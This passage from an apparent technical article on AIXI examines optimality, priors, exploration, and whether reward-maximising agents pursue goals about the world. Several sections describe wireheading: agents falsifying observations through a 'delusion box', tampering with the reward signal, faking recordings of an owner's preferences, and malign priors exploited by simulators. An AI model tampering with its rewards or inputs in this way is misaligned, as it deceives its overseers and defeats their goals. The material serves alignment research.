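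Bowling and colleagues show that reasonable-sounding goals with constraints can violate one of the first four axioms. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1 per cent. A fast plan delivers 10 parcels with a 2 per cent chance of an accident, and a slow plan delivers 5 with no risk. The firm must prefer the slow plan. Now suppose that after the firm chooses a plan, a coin flip decides whether it uses that plan or the slow one. Choosing the fast plan now gives an average of 7.5 parcels with a 1 per cent risk, which is allowed, so the firm prefers the fast plan. Adding the coin flip reverses the firm's preference, which violates independence, so no sum of rewards expresses this goal.

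A goal that no reward can express may still have an optimal policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves this for agents with a fixed number of steps. Suppose the firm cares first about the chance of an accident and counts parcels only to break ties. A safe plan with few parcels then ranks between a dangerous plan and a safe plan with many. Any mixture of those two plans carries some extra risk, which no number of parcels can make up for, so no mixture is exactly as good as the safe plan with few parcels. This violates the last axiom, so no reward expresses the goal. An optimal policy still exists, because that requires only completeness, transitivity and a weaker form of independence called consistency, which says that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed with the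 same gamble in the same proportion.

Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In a counterexample by Colaço Carr and colleagues, an action is good if the history is certain to have begun in a particular way, and bad otherwise. At the start, the best plan is never to take the action. If the history then begins in that way, the best continuation is to take it. No policy is best at both points, although the preferences rank every pair of gambles without contradiction.

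A goal can have an optimal agent even if no reward expresses it. Some reward schemes, however, have no optimal agent because they lack a horizon or a bound.

### Does every agent maximise something?

One objection is that allowing such a wide range of goals makes the claim trivial. Any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which every action follows that policy and 0 to all others. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an article by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches, and attributes this line of argument to the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The argument, as summarised in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make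 a system goal-directed.

The objection still applies if the utility function must be continuous. Such a function can give the twitching creature 1/2 if its first twitch follows the policy, another 1/4 if its second does, and so on. This function is also bounded, and the creature maximises it without learning or predicting anything, because the score depends only on its own actions.

The objection is correct about inferring goals from behaviour, since someone who watches an agent and concludes that it maximises some utility function has learned nothing. The existence claim about AIXI instead starts with a goal, fixed before anyone knows what the agent will do. The claim is that some policy achieves the highest expected value for that goal. This is not trivial, because it is false for the agent that earns 1 − 1/t. Fixing the goal also restricts which behaviour is optimal. In the world with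 two colours, an optimal agent that is rewarded for red starts with A and switches to B if it sees blue. Taking A again after seeing blue would not be optimal for that goal, even though it is optimal for the goal of taking A as often as possible.

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires a further restriction on which utility functions count. *Consequentialists*, an essay on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, attributes the triviality to the theorem not requiring utility functions to be simple. The function that fits the twitching creature must specify every twitch, so it is as complicated as the behaviour it is meant to explain. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a list of a strong player's moves, and it also helps predict the next move.

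## Can AIXI pursue goals about the world, or only about its inputs?

Standard AIXI maximises a number it receives. Suppose an engineer wants paperclips and connects AIXI's reward to a machine that counts them. As long as making paperclips is the only way to raise the count, the agent makes paperclips. If it can raise the count faster by passing one paperclip in front of the sensor again and again, or by rewiring the counter, it will do that instead. This would not be an error by the agent, because its definition refers to the count, not to paperclips.

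An early draft of Armstrong's paper described AIXI as the best possible agent for maximising a utility function. A reader objected that AIXI as defined can maximise only a sensory reward channel. The reader added that one could give AIXI a utility function over its sensory data, but that a utility function over the future of its environment would require major rewriting. Armstrong accepted the correction, so the argument described earlier refers only to reward signals.

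Yudkowsky makes the same point about AIXItl, the computable variant, which can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. It would be hard to adapt the design to an agent whose goal is to create huge diamonds. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't undermine the orthogonality thesis, which requires at least one possible agent for each goal, not that every design can accept every goal. But it does weaken AIXI as the example that proves the thesis. The formulas for "any given goal" that Yudkowsky appeals to must go beyond standard AIXI.

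### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined what agents like AIXI would do if they could falsify their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action acts on the world. The other part is a small program d, which the box applies to each observation o from the world, so the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves observations unchanged, and the agent has to discover that it can alter them. A robot that holds a photograph in front of its own camera has a crude delusion box. The box is part of the environment, so the agent remains separate from its environment, as AIXI's definition requires.

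Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things. One maximises reward, like AIXI, and can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If the agent assigns probability P to the box being real, its expected reward from this plan is at least P per step. Its expected reward from leaving the box alone is at most P · r + (1 − P), where r is the average reward per step it expects to earn without using the box if the box is real. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, that threshold is 2/3. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently confident that the box is real.

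Another agent receives no reward but has a built-in goal, which it counts as achieved when its observations show a certain result. Each step of delay halves its score. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake the observations. Faking them is worth P/8 and reaching the goal is worth 1/1,024, so the agent fakes them if P exceeds 1/128. An agent that scores itself on correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence.

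The exception is an agent that maximises knowledge, measured by how many hypotheses its observations rule out. Faked observations come from a program the agent wrote, so they tell it little about the world behind the box, and it will not consistently use the box. This does not help someone who wants an agent to pursue a different goal, such as making paperclips.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs. The result about knowledge covers only an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The result for the reward maximiser is hard to avoid, because an agent that is nearly certain the box works, and that earns less than the maximum reward without it, expects more reward from using it. This agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, while the agents that score goals or predictions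 have to replace what they see.

Researchers call such behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

### Intervening in the provision of reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a similar conclusion without imagining a special device. Their agent must infer from its rewards what its designers want. Suppose it has received high rewards whenever there were many paperclips. One hypothesis is that reward depends on the number of paperclips, and another is that it depends on the signal sent to the reward input. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, provided nobody has interfered with the signal. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because the reward that arrives is always the reward that was sent.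 But the agent can test whether the paperclips matter by interfering with the signal.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its unknown environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no large initial bias against the signal hypothesis.
- A test between the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little if either is true.
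- If no theoretical argument rules out some feat, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one, such as a person trying to stop it, in any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by definition, since it considers every program and plans with the whole mixture. Whether it has a large bias against the signal hypothesis depends on the lengths of the programs. A simple example shows how large the bias would have to be. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent can spend one step tampering with the signal. If the signal hypothesis is true, tampering yields a reward of 1 on that step and every later one. If the paperclip hypothesis is true, tampering yields 0 on that step, and the agent then goes back to work.

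With n steps left and no discounting, tampering is worth trying if the signal hypothesis has a probability above 0.6/(0.4n + 0.6). This threshold is 60 per cent on the last step, but about 0.15 per cent with 1,000 steps left. If these are the only two hypotheses and the signal hypothesis takes k more bits to write than the paperclip hypothesis, tampering is worth trying when more than 1.5 × 2^k steps remain. For 20 extra bits, that is about 1.6 million steps. A modest bias towards the paperclip hypothesis therefore does not protect the signal from an agent that looks far ahead. A short horizon protects it better, and myopia is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss.

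The bias can also be very large. For an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, "the world is a chess game" is much simpler to specify than "the world contains a computer that simulates chess and stores the score in a memory cell". An agent that works in the physical world already has to model things like computers and memory cells, so specifying the signal hypothesis takes fewer extra bits.

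Some AI alignment researchers object that systems trained with rewards need not pursue reward, just as most people do not spend their lives trying to stimulate their own dopamine. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to trained systems, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which is not trained and maximises reward by definition.

### Utility functions on what the agent perceives

The obvious repair is to take away the reward signal and let the agent do its own scoring. Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). If u is a utility function and $h_m$ is the whole history up to the last step, the agent chooses

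$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} u(h_m)\; \xi(e_k \dots e_m \mid h, a_k \dots a_m).$$

The only change from AIXI is that $u(h_m)$ replaces the sum of rewards. Rewiring a paperclip counter no longer helps the agent unless $u$ depends on the counter's readings.

But u can only score histories, which contain only actions and percepts. If u counts the paperclips in the camera images, the agent can get the same score by showing the camera a photograph of paperclips. Ring and Orseau's agent with a built-in goal received no reward either, and it still used the delusion box. The continuous utility functions of Wyeth and Hutter have the same limitation. Since u also depends on the agent's actions, a designer could give low scores to actions that look like tampering. Alex Mennen, who proposed a different repair in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), points out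 that such instructions would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them.

Dewey also proposed an agent that learns its values. As *value learners and wireheading*, a discussion of the idea, explains, this agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as its history grows. In the formula, the weighted average

$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h_m)\, u(h_m)$$

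takes the place of $u(h_m)$. The designer no longer has to state the goal in advance. If the owner is equally likely to want paperclips or staples, the agent can ask.

The designer has to write the rule P, which determines what counts as evidence for which goal. Suppose the agent could score 0.9 if it were certain the owner wanted paperclips, and 0.4 if it were certain the owner wanted staples. If the two answers are equally likely, asking honestly is worth 0.65 on average. But if the rule accepts any recording of the owner saying "paperclips", including one the agent has faked, then faking one is worth 0.9. A better rule would discount answers the agent brought about itself. But each candidate utility function scores only histories, so even a perfect rule would pick out a goal about actions and percepts.

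### Utility functions on a learned model

People often care about things they can't currently perceive. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner believes they are content because of a mental model built on past observations, and would avoid a delusion that made the model wrong. Hibbard's agent likewise scores its model of the world. It first finds the program q that best explains its history,

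$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where ρ(q) is the prior probability of q. It then works out what the inside of that program is probably like. If z is a possible history of the program's internal states, and q is now λ(h), the utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a bit that takes a new random value every four steps. At each step the agent guesses the bit's value at the next step, and it scores 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the bit is certain to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. It can also overwrite its observation of the bit, but then it loses track of the real one and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves its observations alone. In general, such an agent scores higher when its estimate of the state of the world is more precise, and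 falsified observations make that estimate worse.

Hibbard shows this for two small examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The method also depends on an accurate model. The short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down this concern, arguing that an agent with a badly wrong model has more urgent problems than wireheading.

A more serious difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, so the designer can only describe the target and rely on some procedure to find the part of the learned program that fits. In Hibbard's other example the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because there is exactly one. If there were none, or two, the description would not identify a goal. The part of the program that fits the description can also change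 as the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard's later restatement, notes that the utility function must depend on the entire history because the model does.

Hibbard accepts that the approach can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but expects it to work in the physical world, where a designer can assume there are things such as people and buildings. That is a reasonable hope for practical agents, but as a repair to AIXI it loses much of AIXI's generality, because AIXI assumes only that some program generates its environment. Hibbard's agent also relies on one best program, whereas AIXI plans with all the programs that fit its observations.

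### Utility functions on programs

Mennen's proposal keeps the whole mixture. Everything that happens in a world depends on the program that generates it and on the agent's actions, so Mennen lets the utility function take those two things as its input. In AIXI's formula, one can move the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs without changing the result. Once it is there, one can replace it with u(q, a_1 … a_m), which gives

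$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \;\sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} u(q, a_1 \dots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

If the utility function u correctly counts the paperclips in the world that program q describes, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its camera image, because doing so adds no paperclips to that world. Mennen proved that an agent that lives forever has an optimal policy if u is bounded and continuous. If u is bounded but not continuous, the agent can still choose a policy at the start whose value is as close as one likes to the best achievable, and follow it from then on.

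This agent can have goals about things it will never perceive. Suppose two programs return the same percepts whatever the agent does. In the 2-bit program, the factory on the agent's screen is real, and machine A makes 9 paperclips. In the 3-bit program, the pictures from machine A are a film, and A makes none. Machine B makes 5 in both. The programs have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so A's expected output is 6 paperclips, more than B's 5, and the agent chooses A.

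The agent can never correct those probabilities from experience, because no percept distinguishes the two worlds. When its goal is about something unobservable, its choices therefore depend permanently on its prior. If a different universal machine reversed the programs' lengths, A would have an expected output of 3, and the agent would always choose B.

One can also translate Mennen's utility function back into a utility function on histories. The score of a history is the average of u over all programs consistent with it, weighted by 2^−ℓ(q). In the example, histories in which the agent chose A score 6 and those in which it chose B score 5. An agent that maximises these scores makes the same choices as Mennen's. So a utility function on histories can represent a goal about the world, but only by incorporating the agent's entire prior. In general, no program can calculate such a function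 exactly.

### Paperclips in every possible program

Computing Mennen's u requires working out everything that happens in a program's world and how desirable it is. For paperclips, this means counting them in every program in Solomonoff's mixture. But the programs vary freely in their ontology, the kinds of things that make up their worlds. One program might track atoms, and another might store the values of fields at points in space. A third might calculate the camera images by some shortcut that never represents separate objects. The programs share no vocabulary in which a designer could define "paperclip" for all of them. This problem was the main reason for the correction to Armstrong's draft.

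A designer might write a procedure that searches a program's memory for atoms in the shape of a paperclip. The procedure would return zero for every program that does not store atoms in the expected format, and this can do more damage than leaving the agent without a goal. Suppose the agent gives 99.9 per cent probability to a program that uses fields and 0.1 per cent to one that uses atoms. The procedure never finds paperclips in the field program, so that program adds zero to the value of every action, and the agent behaves as if the atom program were certainly true. If some action would make ten paperclips according to the atom program but shut down the factory according to the field program, the agent takes that action and almost certainly shuts down the factory.

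If the agent instead learned what a paperclip is from examples, it would again face the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because it receives the examples as percepts. "Something that looks like a paperclip to the camera" would fit all the examples as well as "paperclip" does.

Goals that refer to the universal machine avoid the difficulty. Every program runs on the same machine, so a utility function can count the zeros that a program writes on a part of the tape that the agent never sees. This goal concerns something beyond the agent's inputs and has a definite meaning in every program. It helps little in defining ordinary goals, because two programs that describe the same paperclips may write different numbers of zeros.

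The difficulty also disappears if the agent knows which program generates its world. The designer can then inspect that program and define paperclips in its terms, much as the rules of chess define a win. Yudkowsky's claim about any given goal concerns agents that are larger than their environments, so they have room for a complete model. Such an agent would be an existence proof for a planner with a goal about a known world, but it would not cover AIXI's remarkable ability to start with almost no knowledge of its world.

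### Which goals the proof covers

For AIXI as Hutter defined it, the proof covers goals of receiving reward, provided the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Dewey's change extends the proof to continuous utility functions on histories, so an optimal agent exists for the goal of seeing paperclips, or of seeing a report that the factory has made them. Mennen's change also extends it to every bounded and continuous utility function on programs and actions.

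If some function gives the correct number of actual paperclips for every program and every sequence of actions, then an optimal agent exists for a bounded, continuous version of it, such as one that discounts later paperclips. Nobody has to be able to write the function down, since the claim is only that the agent is definable. But no such function would exist if some programs describe worlds so unlike ours that there is no fact about how many paperclips they contain. Many different functions would then agree with our use of the word "paperclip" in familiar worlds and disagree elsewhere, and each would have its own optimal agent.

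## In what sense is AIXI optimal, and how far does that depend on its prior?

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but only relative to its own prior. Someone with a different prior would calculate a different average over environments and might prefer a different agent.

No agent could get the highest reward in every environment. Suppose that in one world, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while pressing the right button first gives 0 forever. In another world, the buttons are swapped. An agent has to press one before it has seen anything, so it must fail in one of the worlds. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that AIXI might meet whatever its prior.

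### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal for any universal prior. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that does nothing.

To see why, suppose a challenger does better than some policy P in some environment. The two policies must respond differently to at least one history, where, for example, P waits and the challenger presses a button. Some program reproduces that history, then from then on gives a reward of 1 at every step to an agent that waited and 0 to one that pressed. P does better there, so the challenger is not at least as good as P in every environment. The program only has to store one finite history and one action, so it exists even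 if P is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter call such worlds "buddy environments", and the class of all computable environments contains one for every policy and every challenger. For this reason, Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rejects Pareto optimality as a useful standard for general agents.

### Self-optimising policies

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero as the history grows. Kim and Lee use a demanding version in which the policy must continue from a history that another policy produced. Hutter showed in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of that class is too. This holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class some weight.

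This is a strong result for classes of environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future, and an agent can get from any situation to any other. Every mistake is therefore reversible, and a misleading prior only slows the agent down, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

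AIXI's own class of environments, however, has no self-optimising policy. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1/2, while taking B once leads to a reward of 1 for ever in one world and 0 for ever in another. An agent that has only taken A can't tell which world it is in. From that point, any policy will either avoid B and miss the higher reward in the first world, or try B and get 0 for ever in the second. Hutter's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for AIXI itself.

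### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where w_ν is the universal prior's weight for environment ν and V is the value of π there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because the sum is the same average that defines AIXI. An agent that uses the same prior to minimise reward has the lowest score, although it is just as good at predicting and planning.

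The score means less because no set of weights is clearly right, and the weights depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter show how much difference this can make. Suppose AIXI's first action on some machine is A, and that in one environment starting with A leads to 0 for ever and starting with anything else leads to 1 for ever. A new prior could give this environment 99 per cent of the weight and divide the remaining 1 per cent as the old prior did. It would still be universal, because every computable environment would still have some weight. Under the new prior, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

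Whichever universal machine is used to define the score, AIXI can be given a prior, based on a different universal machine, that makes it score almost the minimum. Also, for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, the score can be defined using a universal machine for which that policy scores almost the maximum.

### The dogmatic prior

The machine also affects what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and treat it as a dogma. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever after the first deviation. They then combine the two into a new universal mixture,

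$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε can be any small positive number. As long as following π has an expected value above ε, following π is the only optimal action.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The weights of ν and ξ are then in the ratio 100 to 1, so the agent gives about 99 per cent probability to the hypothesis that any deviation earns zero for ever. It habitually presses button A, which pays 0.05 each time. Button B would in fact pay 1 each time. Even if ξ predicted this with certainty, pressing B would have an expected value of only 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent keeps pressing A and earns a twentieth of what it could.

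The agent never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts while it presses A. Even after a million steps, Bayes' rule leaves the threat's probability at 99 per cent. Pressing B once and receiving any reward would refute the threat. But the expected value of pressing B, 0.01, already includes everything the agent could gain from that discovery, so the test is not worth the risk. The agent would press B only if the threat's probability were below 95 per cent, or if pressing A yielded less than 0.01.

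The problem appears even in very simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. It earns 1/3 per step on average, while guessing by coin toss earns 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead escapes the dogma, because it loses no reward by deviating once it expects the dogma's next guess to be wrong. When the task is to choose among slot machines, a dogmatic AIXI can stay forever at any machine that pays something.

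Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, m. When there are two possible actions, every program on their machine begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same chance of leading to any given result. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

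### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

The same change of prior does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor. Moving 99 per cent of the weight to one hypothesis leaves the others with a hundredth of their former weight, as if their programs had become about 7 bits longer. By the bound given earlier, 7 extra bits add at most about 2.4 to the total expected squared error over an endless sequence. In general, a change of machine adds at most a constant to this error.

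A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so each bad prediction produces evidence against the hypotheses behind it. An agent, however, sees only what follows the action it took. The agent in the example correctly expects 0.05 from button A, but it is wrong about button B and collects no data on it. A difference between machines that hardly matters for prediction can therefore determine an agent's behaviour permanently.

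One response is to require a natural machine, one that doesn't give short programs to strange environments. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other, but someone has to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that the weights never reach a stable distribution.

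The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but they don't show that an ordinary programming language is one. In such a language, a program for the dogmatic environment must specify both the habit and the threat, so it probably gets very little prior weight. But without further assumptions about the machine, Leike and Hutter could not guarantee that AIXI succeeds even with slot machines.

### Learning to act well in the long run

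*Asymptotic* optimality allows an agent any number of early mistakes, as long as it eventually acts well. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* by Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defines two versions, both based on the gap between the best value achievable from the agent's current position and the value of what the agent does. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the gap's running average to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes at ever longer intervals. For example, if one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three, a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse machine, as long as the share of its time spent there tends to zero.

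Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. Choosing a better universal machine to define AIXI's prior therefore cannot make it optimal in this sense.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A speculative action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming, 1/4 to it being the first step, and decreasing probabilities to later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the speculative action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action,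 so a Bayes-optimal agent explores early on.

Now suppose the agent tries the speculative action at step 100 and gets a reward of 0. The probability that the action will never give a reward is then 102/103, or about 99 per cent, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore never tries it again. If the action starts to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on. Unlike the dogmatic prior, this prior isn't perverse, and the agent's calculation is sensible.

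### Agents that keep exploring

Other agents have better long-run guarantees because they explore more than a Bayesian calculation recommends. One uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to AIXI's setting. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment always has some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false hypothesis implies more reward than the true environment gives, the agent will eventually draw that too, act on it and find out that it is false.

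Kim and Lee describe a more recent agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). It predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, without modelling its environment or planning. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random action instead.

The table compares these agents with BayesExp, which comes from Tor Lattimore's work, and Inq, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. "Gap" means the same as above.

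| Agent | How it explores | Long-run guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts on a hypothesis drawn at random | The expected gap shrinks to zero | The true environment is among its hypotheses |
| BayesExp | In bursts, when it expects to learn enough | The average gap shrinks to zero | Its horizon grows more slowly than its age |
| Inq | More often, the more it expects to learn | The gap itself shrinks to zero | Its horizon is bounded |
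| AIQI | At random, at a constant rate | The gap eventually stays within any chosen tolerance | Its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards |

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, which rules out AIXI. Inq settled the open question of whether a randomised policy could be.

AIQI's tolerance determines how often it may act at random. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem requires at most one random action in 10,000. AIQI also comes within the same tolerance of Bayes-optimality in the long run, but it is not self-optimising. If it takes over from a poor policy, it learns how well each action turns out when that policy chooses all the later ones, so it may choose badly.

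### What exploration costs

An agent that eventually acts well can act badly for a long time first. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose there are 100 others and the first machine pays 0.995. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays with the first machine earns only 0.5 less than an agent that knows the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best, so it earns about 50 less. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and so never becomes asymptotically optimal, but most people would prefer its results.

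Thompson sampling can achieve a Legg–Hutter score as close to AIXI's as the designer likes and still be asymptotically optimal. The universal mixture ξ is one of the environments in AIXI's class, so the designer can give it a prior probability close to 1. The agent then draws ξ most of the time and acts as AIXI would.

Some mistakes are irreversible, however, and asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid them. It compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. In a trap where every action gives no reward, every action is optimal, so an agent that falls in can still meet the standard. Leike and colleagues proved that if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting is well behaved, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy followed from the start, tends to zero, but this guarantee does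 not hold in general without recovery.

Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying dangerous actions, so its risk of destruction accumulates. Suppose an agent has jumped off a certain cliff three times and survived. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after a fourth jump. If the agent never jumps again, it never becomes optimal in that environment, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must jump a fourth time. The same argument applies to the fifth jump and every later one. If each jump carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 1 in 23,000.

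The theorem shows that, if no course of action in the real world gives nearly maximal reward for ever, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer do anything dangerous to itself would have lost many ordinary abilities.

They propose a more modest standard. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human, and asks for help less and less often. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, provided its horizon is bounded. Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's caution, and it may never find anything much better than what the mentor would try.

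### Is AIXI's caution a defect?

Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's behaviour reasonable in light of their theorem. Depending on its prior and experience, AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. An agent that has to test every potential danger is a poor model of intelligence, so AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is not by itself a serious objection to it.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on utility functions, extends this defence to the bad priors. In Wyeth's view, the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and no prior represents pure ignorance, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. An agent with false knowledge will naturally act badly. Others can also correct it by supplying data, because AIXI learns from whatever history it has. If somebody made the dogmatic agent press button B once, the reward would show that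 the threat was false.

This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI is badly designed, since any agent must start from some assumptions and cannot safely test them all. But accepting it means giving up the idea that AIXI is optimal from an impartial point of view. Leike and Hutter reach the same conclusion and call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

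### The malign-prior argument

Leike and Hutter chose their bad machines deliberately, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior might mislead its users even on an ordinary machine. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument at greater length.

The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so some programs with substantial weight simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these and work out that someone elsewhere relies on the universal prior for important decisions. They could then reproduce that person's observations somewhere in their own universe, so that their universe fits the data as a hypothesis. Later, they could change the observations they produce to influence a decision. If the program that simulates their universe and locates these observations were 10 bits shorter than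 the program for the real world, it would have 1,024 times the weight. That ratio would stay the same until the two programs made different predictions.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth used to reject this argument. Wyeth thought that the universal prior weighs evidence properly, so if it gives serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, we should too, and this wouldn't be an attack. Wyeth now finds the argument plausible, but sees it as a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. This is closely connected to the dogmatic prior. An agent will notice if a reward promised by a simulator doesn't arrive, but if it always obeys a threat, it never tests it, so the threat can stay credible for ever.

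Readers disagreed in the discussion of Wyeth's post. One expected the argument to collapse once someone tried to formalise it. Another pointed out that the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors gives little protection, because a hostile hypothesis can predict correctly for years and then make one false prediction when it matters. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* contends that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the problem. The argument remains informal. It gives a reason to doubt that a natural machine would be enough to make the prior trustworthy, but nobody has proved that hostile hypotheses would dominate.

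### A prior as well as a goal

The existence claim must be stated relative to a prior. For every suitable goal and every universal prior, there is a policy with the highest expected value under that prior. Different priors give different agents, so the claim doesn't identify one most capable agent for each goal. Being optimal for some universal prior also doesn't guarantee much ability, because doing nothing is very nearly optimal for some of these priors.

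Two agents with the same prior but different goals may also differ greatly in how well they do, even though the definition applies to both goals in the same way. An agent with the dogmatic prior that wants its reward signal to be as low as possible presses B at once, because the threatened punishment, zero for ever, is what it wants. It receives 1, learns that the threat was false, and can go back to A, which gives the lowest signal available. An agent with the same prior that wants a high signal presses A for ever and never finds out about B.

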